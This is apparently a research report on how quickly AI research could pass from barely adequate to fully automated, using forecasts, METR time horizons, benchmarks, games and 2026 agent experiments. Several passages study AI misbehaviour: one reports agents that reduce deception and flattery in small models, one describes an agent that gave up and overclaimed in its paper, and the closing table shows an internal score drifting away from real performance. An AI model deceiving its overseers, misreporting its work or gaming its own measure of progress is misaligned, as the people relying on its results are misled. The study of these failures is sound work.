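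A hypothetical example isolates the second effect. Suppose parity is equally likely to come in 2028, 2031 or 2045, and expert-beating AI follows one, two or eight years later respectively. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, so subtracting them gives the correct median gap of two years. Counting only the cases where parity comes before 2035 excludes 2045 and leaves an average gap of 1.5 years. Some of the difference between Greenblatt's two numbers therefore comes from excluding late arrivals, and 1.75 years would be too short for someone who expects parity in the 2040s.

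The same doubt applies to Cotra's three years. If she got "another couple of years" by comparing her median dates, the typical gap in her forecast would be shorter than her wording suggests.

Greenblatt's probabilities hint at an even shorter stretch. He gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, and perhaps a 26% chance that research would by then be so automated that firing everyone would slow it by only about 5%. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 30 percentage points fall in 2028, spread evenly over the year. If near-full automation always came four months after parity, 4 of those points would slip into 2029, leaving 26%. But the 26% is a rough figure, and the gap would be two months at 28% and six months at 24%. AIs that had automated research this fully might also still get stuck later.

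Greenblatt thinks an AI general enough to keep noticing and recovering from its mistakes can finish tasks of any length, and that each doubling of its time horizon comes more easily than the last. He believes AIs have already entered this phase on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas.

Most AI research is different, because checking a result takes an expensive experiment or good judgement. He expected judgement to improve much more slowly than general ability at long tasks, since it seemed to come mostly from pretraining, which was advancing perhaps a half or a third as fast as AI overall. At the current rate, he thought, AIs were at least several years away from matching the research judgement of top experts. The interval could therefore be long if agents become adequate through tireless coding while their judgement still lags. It would be much shorter if automated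 research sped up the improvement of judgement.

### Metaculus and the months to superintelligence

In late 2021, a user called casens (2021) asked forecasters on the online platform Metaculus how much time would separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). In mid-2026 their median estimate was 28.1 months.

| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
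|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 months | 42.2 months | 141.6 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 8.2 months | 29.9 months | 120 months |
| mid-2026 | 357 | 8.5 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |

The median forecast on casens's question fell by a third within two years, with nearly all of the drop in the first eight months. Forecasters' disagreement has hardly narrowed. In mid-2026 they gave a 25% chance that the transition would take less than nine months and a 25% chance that it would take almost ten years or more. In July 2025, according to Metaculus, they gave a 12% chance to more than fifty years and a 1% chance to less than a day.

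Neither of the main question's endpoints matches those of the interval in this report. A weakly general AI might not be able to do AI research, and a superintelligence would probably be far more capable than indefinite competence requires. The estimate also changes with the second endpoint. In October 2025, the main question stood at 32.6 months, while a companion question about a superintelligent "oracle" (usually a system that only answers questions) had a median of 22.4 months.

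Forecasts on the platform aren't very consistent with each other either. In mid-2026 the median dates were September 2027 for the first weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first fully general one, 38 months later. Adding 28.1 months to the first date would put superintelligence in early 2030, before general AI. Some of the mismatch arises because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The groups of forecasters also differed, since about 1,900 gave a date for general AI and only 357 gave a duration. The superintelligence question is scheduled to close in 2150, so its forecasters may not find out how accurate they were for a very long time.

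### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

AI researchers know from experience which parts of their work take the most time, which forecasters usually have to guess. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

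Each researcher first chose an AI project that had taken them at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how quickly the field would make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The table's last column converts each answer into the time needed for three years' worth of progress. Where a researcher gave an estimate only for a longer period, the conversion assumes a constant pace.

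| Researcher | Speed-up of own project | Overall pace | Three years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 24 months |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 1.5 | 11 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years in 3 | 2 months |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 4 months |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 12 months |

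The researchers disagreed about whether progress would speed up or slow down, as well as how long it would take. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress within four months, but the next seven to take about three years. This resembles Nesov's suspicion that AIs would find the easy improvements quickly and then have to wait. Researcher 5 expected progress to speed up, with the later seven years' worth taking no more than about a year. Researcher 4's view therefore gives a shorter interval than Researcher 5's if little progress separates adequacy from indefinite competence, but a longer one if a lot does.

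Most of the five thought the main constraint would be the time and computing that experiments need, but they disagreed about how far good researchers could work around it. One estimated that eliminating every bug would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others estimated a factor of two to five. One thought that allocating people and computing better would make a whole project 10 to 100 times as fast, while another thought it would hardly matter. All five have direct experience of the work, so ignorance of how laboratories operate can't fully explain the disagreement.

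Kokotajlo and Lifland took an average speed-up of about fivefold from a survey that was very probably this one, since it had the same set-up and number of researchers. AI 2027's short first gap therefore isn't independent support for these answers. Forethought also found its interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade.

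A bigger limitation for estimating the interval is that the imaginary copies were as capable as the staff they replaced, so they were presumably indefinitely competent from the first day. The researchers estimated how fast such AIs would work, but nobody asked them how long weaker AIs would take to become that capable.

### Where 25 researchers part ways

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews about the path towards automation, conducted with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

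Seventeen respondents described roughly the same path, from coding assistants to systems that carry out parts of a project and then to AIs that run complete research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen after AIs became autonomous developers, which is about where the interval in this report begins. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would need only "a little bit of actual work" to be very good at AI research. Another expected change to be so gradual that no single moment would stand out.

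Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was validation, because AIs can easily produce many ideas but must tell the good ones from the bad. A researcher at a leading company likewise thought self-improvement required a model to judge and rank its own answers, which models had only recently begun to do. The researcher expected that once models did this well enough, the shortage of human time would no longer limit progress. This agrees with Nesov's argument for a short interval.

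A doctoral student argued the opposing case, saying that nobody can reliably recognise a field-changing idea before it has changed the field, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the valuable ideas are exceptions. Sceptics in the study argued that AIs would need fundamental breakthroughs to escape local optima (designs that no small change improves) and keep advancing without human oversight. If they are right, AIs could be adequate researchers for years and still get stuck.

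Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This split doesn't show which group's judgement is better. Company researchers said they had seen sceptical predictions fail first-hand, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics described a culture in which talk of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot.

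Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random. They invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through personal connections and recommendations. The first author alone devised the categories for analysing the transcripts, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted participants' positions for the charts.

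The answers are also hard to apply because interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI develops a better one faster than before, and which eventually needs no human intervention. Someone who expected AIs to continue the research indefinitely but slowly could have accepted only the second half of that definition. The published results don't include an estimate of how many months any stage would last.

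### Four pictures of automation

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a day and a half of closed discussion. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levelled off much earlier. Participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures, with quite different implications for the interval:

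- *Explosion.* AIs take over an ever larger share of the research, and the resulting speed overcomes each bottleneck soon after it appears. The interval would be short.
- *Fizzle.* AIs take over the work in the same way, but research yields too little to keep improvements compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early. The interval could be short, long or endless, depending on whether AIs have stopped getting stuck by then.
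- *Amdahl's law*, named after a rule about the limits of speeding up part of a computer system. Some activities, such as devising whole research programmes, stay beyond the reach of AI. If research can't continue without them, the interval never begins.
- *Expanding pie.* Each time AIs master the existing work, further progress requires some new kind of contribution that only people can make.

The most serious challenge to an estimate of months is the "expanding pie", the possibility that AI research will keep producing new kinds of tasks. AIs could learn every task that the research now involves, pass Cotra's test for adequacy, and then get stuck when the research changed. Even a very fast system would then need human help repeatedly.

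Observers can also begin to test this picture while people still work in the laboratories. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If they do, people will probably remain necessary for longer. If their remaining work just shrinks, that would suggest a short interval, though the next new kind of work might not have appeared yet.

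The report also includes an anecdote from an employee of a leading AI company, who said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Nesov wants AIs to automate this kind of task-building, but here a person was still directing it, and the report doesn't describe the quality of the environments.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the main disagreement in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When AIs struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one person might have seen a sign of limited general intelligence, while another might have blamed the software around the model. When AIs automate more tasks, a sceptic can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a similar disagreement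 over economic growth, in which each side has an explanation for the other's mistakes. She thought it might help to ask people for many short-range predictions, have them explain how these relate to their wider views, and check later who was right.

The workshop adds less independent opinion than its long list of names might suggest, because Greenblatt co-wrote its report and the small group of people who publish forecasts about automated AI research read and quote one another.

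### How far the answers move

Small changes in wording can affect a forecast more than evidence does. Cotra recalled a panel of about ten investors, technologists and safety specialists whose moderator asked whether AI that could do everything humans can do would probably exist by 2030. At least seven raised their hands. Soon afterwards, eight of the panelists said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them on this, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI. An estimate of the months between AGI and superintelligence would depend just as heavily on what the person meant by AGI.

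Forecasters who define their terms carefully still change their minds. In early 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He then moved back towards later dates within a week, just from thinking about it more, and called his guesses unstable. These revisions concern when automation arrives and, like the AI Futures Project's updates, needn't change how long the transition is expected to take.

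In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In August she scored ten predictions about other tasks, from organising a child's birthday party to writing a publishable mathematics paper. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, AIs seemed to be reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

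If the same factor applied to Cotra's three years from adequacy to supremacy, that period would shrink to 24–28 months. Cotra did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the larger milestones. She had chosen the test tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also the easiest for AI systems.

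## How fast measured abilities have gone from first success to reliability

Cotra's scored predictions cover less than a year of progress on a few tasks. METR's longer record starts with models from 2019 and tracks how AI systems came to succeed at tasks they had always failed. If AI research has yet to reach adequacy, as Cotra thinks, that record can't include the interval this report asks about. But it shows how long similar progress took in other kinds of work, while people still did most of the research behind it.

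### What METR measures

METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to complete them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, which falls from near certainty on short tasks to near zero on long ones. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

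Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long task has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system is a better example, because each repair can expose a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. One would expect agents to get stuck on work like that.

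METR's first results, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), showed that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold growth a year. In January 2026, METR revised the tasks and added longer ones, and it then measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth a year (METR, 2026).

The newest models soon became too good for METR's tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR also had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements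 above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's David Rein had already told people to take the noise seriously, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is slower than doubling every 89 days but still nearly twice as fast as the original trend.

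### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or seven doublings. Those doublings would take about 20 months at 89 days each, or 28 months at four months each. Going from a 40-hour week to a working year would take between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each.

A one-year horizon is an arbitrary threshold, though. Going from there to a 40-year career takes just over five more doublings, or about 21 months at four months per doubling, and reaching the accumulated work of a whole field would take longer still. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes unlimited, so the trend alone can't give a date for indefinite competence.

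The interval could still end if agents' time horizons keep growing at a steady exponential rate, because a population of agents can divide up a project, retry the parts that fail and leave notes for one another. People keep AI research going this way, even though each person works on it for a few decades at most. The agents would need a horizon as long as the longest piece of work they couldn't divide. Nobody knows how long that piece is, and its length could change the estimate by years. If it is a month of work, agents that can already do a week's work are about two doublings away.

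### Whether the doublings get shorter

The horizon would become unlimited on a definite date if growth were *superexponential*, with each doubling taking a fixed fraction *f* of the time the last one took. If the first doubling took *D* days, all the doublings together would take *D*/(1 − *f*) days. The table uses a *D* of 120 days and starts from a horizon of 16 hours.

| *f* | 16 hours to 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours to unlimited | Total |
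|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 days | never | never |
| 0.95 | 724 days | 1,676 days | 2,400 days |
| 0.9 | 626 days | 574 days | 1,200 days |
| 0.8 | 474 days | 126 days | 600 days |

In every row, the horizon takes between 16 and 28 months to reach a working year. The time after that depends almost entirely on *f*. If AI research became adequate when the horizon was about a working year, the interval from then to indefinite competence would last four months with an *f* of 0.8, 19 months with 0.9 and more than four and a half years with 0.95. This is the simplest way to estimate the number of months from METR's data.

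An infinite horizon here means that a task's length no longer affects whether an AI can complete it. Greenblatt expects this of AIs that keep noticing and recovering from their mistakes, reasoning that a month-long project takes much the same skills as a year-long one.

METR's findings give the argument some support. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But Ord found almost no change between older and newer models in how steeply the risk of failure drops as a task goes on. If newer models were getting much better at recovering from mistakes, their risk should drop more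 steeply.

The horizons alone don't settle the matter. METR fitted straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves to models released up to March 2025. The hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a particular date, fitted much worse than the exponential. To be cautious, Thomas Kwa left superexponential growth out of his simpler forecasting model for METR.

A superexponential forecast from AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, which the forum user tdko called strong evidence against the forecast, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. On that reading, the forecast was only months too early. This answers tdko's objection but doesn't confirm the forecast,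 because one large jump fits several curves.

A single speed-up would also look superexponential for a while. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing the share of computing they used for reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once that share is large. The first sign of the faster pace came from only six models.

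A rough calculation shows how poorly the data constrains *f*. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so reaching 16 hours took eight doublings. If the doubling time fell smoothly from seven months to four over those doublings, *f* is about 0.93 and all the remaining doublings would take nearly five years. If it fell from seven months to 89 days, *f* is about 0.90 and the remaining doublings would take less than two and a half years. METR's data supports either the four-month or the 89-day figure, depending on which models and tasks are included.

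### From half the time to four times out of five

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% one. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
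| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

In August 2025, the best model at the time succeeded half the time on tasks a little over two hours long. The best model by the following April succeeded at least 80% of the time on tasks of that length. The change took eight months at most, though METR revised its tasks in between.

Higher success rates take longer to reach. Ord's first analysis put four years between 50% and 99% success, which would shrink to about two if horizons double every four months. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. It expects the 99% trend to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, since those two horizons have grown at similar rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is less willing to assume that.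 He regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI and points out that there is no data at 95% or 99%.

An agent's average success rate can also include tasks on which it never succeeds. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed third. An agent that had to complete the tasks it always failed would be stuck, whatever its average, so the interval depends more on when no such tasks remain than on when the average reaches 80%.

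### Tests that went from near zero to near full marks

Scores on some benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, have also risen quickly. The first three rows of the table come from Import AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives the scores for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) give the scores for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

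| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to real software) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, April 2026 | about 30 months |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing papers from their code) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 | 15 months |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
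| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |

The most striking rise was on FrontierMath, where scores on one tier went from 5% to 97.6%. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6%, later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, so AIs have now solved every problem in the set. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut the tier from 50 to 43, but those corrections can't explain much of the rise.

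Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the software around the model. People can solve all of its environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing what the model keeps in its context. Better memory tools closed nearly all of the remaining gap without anyone training a new model. If research agents get stuck for similar reasons, some obstacles could disappear within days of a person or an AI finding the right tool.

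These climbs are a biased sample. People who design a benchmark choose problems slightly too hard for current models, so measurement starts when success is already close. Benchmarks that models master quickly also attract more attention than those on which scores rise slowly.

How fast a benchmark score rises also depends on how the designers choose the problems. If the problems are all about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, whereas the same improvement moves the score by a few points if their difficulty varies widely. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small change in a benchmark score can be a very large change in ability, or the reverse. We therefore can't infer from a benchmark's rise from 5% to 95% in 14 months that AI research would go from adequacy to indefinite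 competence in about the same time.

Human researchers produced these gains, with increasing help from AI. To go from barely capable to indefinitely competent without human help, AIs would have to do that work themselves, which Nesov thinks they could learn to do.

### Chess and Go

Games have the longest histories, and those histories include the stage when human help stopped being useful. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played in human chess tournaments at the level of a modest amateur. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. That is roughly parity in Cotra's sense, since the best machine could now outplay the best human.

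People remained useful partners for some time after that. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, and some of the losing teams included grandmasters. Over roughly the next decade, programs became so strong that human help rarely improved their play. Chess programs therefore took around 10 to 20 years to get from parity to supremacy, a stage that Cotra expects to take about a year in AI research.

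Progress in Go was much faster. In 2012 the best programs still needed a head start of about four stones to beat a strong professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional, Fan Hui, without a head start in October 2015, then beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Later that year DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It began with random moves and within three days was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

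A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way and overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Programmers had been improving chess programs for half a century by then. This is a very favourable precedent for Nesov's mechanism, because a system that generated its own practice passed through the entire range of human ability almost at once. However, the three days and the four hours don't include the years people spent inventing the method. If automated researchers lacked an equally good method for research, they would have to invent one themselves.

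Go also shows that a very strong system can still have a serious weakness. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human professional in normal play, by using a flaw that another program had discovered. KataGo often failed to detect that an opponent was slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones, and millions of games against itself hadn't corrected this. Automated researchers that trained only on problems they had created could likewise be much better than people at most research and still have a weakness they never found.

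Both games have fixed rules and undisputed results, and a program can play millions of games for little more than the cost of electricity. Research has none of these advantages in full, and nobody can replay years of it to see which direction works best. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, raises another point against the analogy. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee looked like real insight, and he thinks it is a weakly discouraging sign that AI has produced nothing more impressive of that kind in the ten years since.

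### Work that is harder to check

Much of the work in AI research is more like running a small business than playing Go. METR's original tasks leave out most of this work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A large training run is nearly the opposite, since it uses scarce computing power for months and an early mistake can waste most of it.

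Progress outside software seems to follow similar curves, but at different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth in other fields too, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and have trained models hardest, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

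Some of METR's November tests depended on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation resembles the task-building that Nesov's argument requires of AIs, so this weakness could lengthen the interval.

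Open-ended work can be difficult even when the result is easy to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric* that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The two most successful models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. People had spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1%, so the two models were competitive with people for small gains but fell behind as the budget grew. By this measure, AIs have only just started to make progress alone on a problem that people have already studied thoroughly.

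Success rates on real research are rising, though more slowly than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour ones. The odds of success on the shorter tasks nearly tripled in those seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete 80% of the shorter tasks about 10 months after October 2026 and 95% about 21 months after it. At these rates, going from 5% to 95% would take around three years for either group, longer than for any benchmark in the table.

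Naam used such records to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. But Naam found that the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend. If the horizon for real research takes eight months to double instead of four, every duration based on METR's pace doubles, and the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year take more than four and a half years.

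## Experiments that leave AI agents to do research alone

In 2026, several groups gave agents a research problem, a budget and as little help as possible, and recorded what happened over days or weeks. None of these experiments ran for long enough, or covered enough models, to measure the interval. But the results show where agents get stuck now, and which of those obstacles people already know how to remove.

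### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers from the original teams, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

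One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control separate traits of its personality. The other was how to build an alarm that would go off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data was becoming less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could use the web, run experiments on rented processors, start other agents and spend $3,000 on its own tokens. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent five days, then a sixth because its draft still fell short. They also repaired a fault in the software that ran the agents and asked for more readable final versions, but gave no advice specific to either question.

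The authors rejected both papers for reasons other than engineering, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out that a missing directory was crashing four rented machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

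The agents also started with sensible ideas, close to the ones the authors had tried first. They went wrong when early results were disappointing:

- The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five.
- The agent building the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on mostly artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.
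- Each agent could ask another AI to review its draft. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never once recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unspent.

Both agents worked steadily for six days, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. Kirgis and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that several more weeks would not have helped. A research programme that got stuck without people would look like this, with agents still active but extra time making no difference.

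They repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using OpenAI's own agent software, and the paper was again poor. This agent found real data to test on, which the first had barely used. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two papers are a tiny sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway superintelligence is not imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just stuck to their first conclusions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which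 may have led one of them to make its sweeping negative claim.

Bias among the reviewers probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything. That matters for Nesov's argument because a reliable AI reviewer could supply the training signal that open-ended research now lacks.

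### Work that a program can check

Agents get much further when they can easily test their own work. Ryan Greenblatt's experiments for Redwood Research in early 2026 included two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents appeared to do 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though with bugs and missing features.

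Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he reused for other tasks. He also had to remind the agents which measures mattered, and tell them to tidy their code and to keep going when they thought they had finished. The agents often made poor choices about what to do next, but they could write tests and keep repairing whatever failed, so a poor choice delayed the project without ruining it.

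He then gave a similar set-up a hard problem in AI research: improving something that people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. A program could easily check this task too, so easy checking can't have been enough for the agents to do well. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly adjusted details, and they lost a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

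In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that agents did better at one kind of AI research. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. In each cycle an agent searched the literature, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score.

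The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a longer version, two groups of twelve agents each spent a week on a much bigger model and reduced all ten behaviours together.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven behaviours for which the researchers proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, which is more relevant to the interval.

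People had still made some important choices in advance. They picked the behaviours, validated the tests and required a method to improve three to five of them at once. When Chen and colleagues let agents train against a single test, the results didn't carry over to others. Agents working without people would have to choose on their own to use more than one test.

In one early trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model on measures of the ten behaviours. The agents did part of the work of producing a leading model, but they were correcting its behaviour rather than giving it a research skill they lacked themselves.

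### When the internal score stopped meaning anything

A research programme can also fail because its measure of progress stops tracking anything useful. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Amazon that ran into this problem and overcame it. The agents had to train a 30-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles in a public competition. They worked through four rounds over several weeks, with no human intervention between the initial set-up and the final submission. In each round, eight agents tried different changes to the training, and then another agent studied the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round.

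| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

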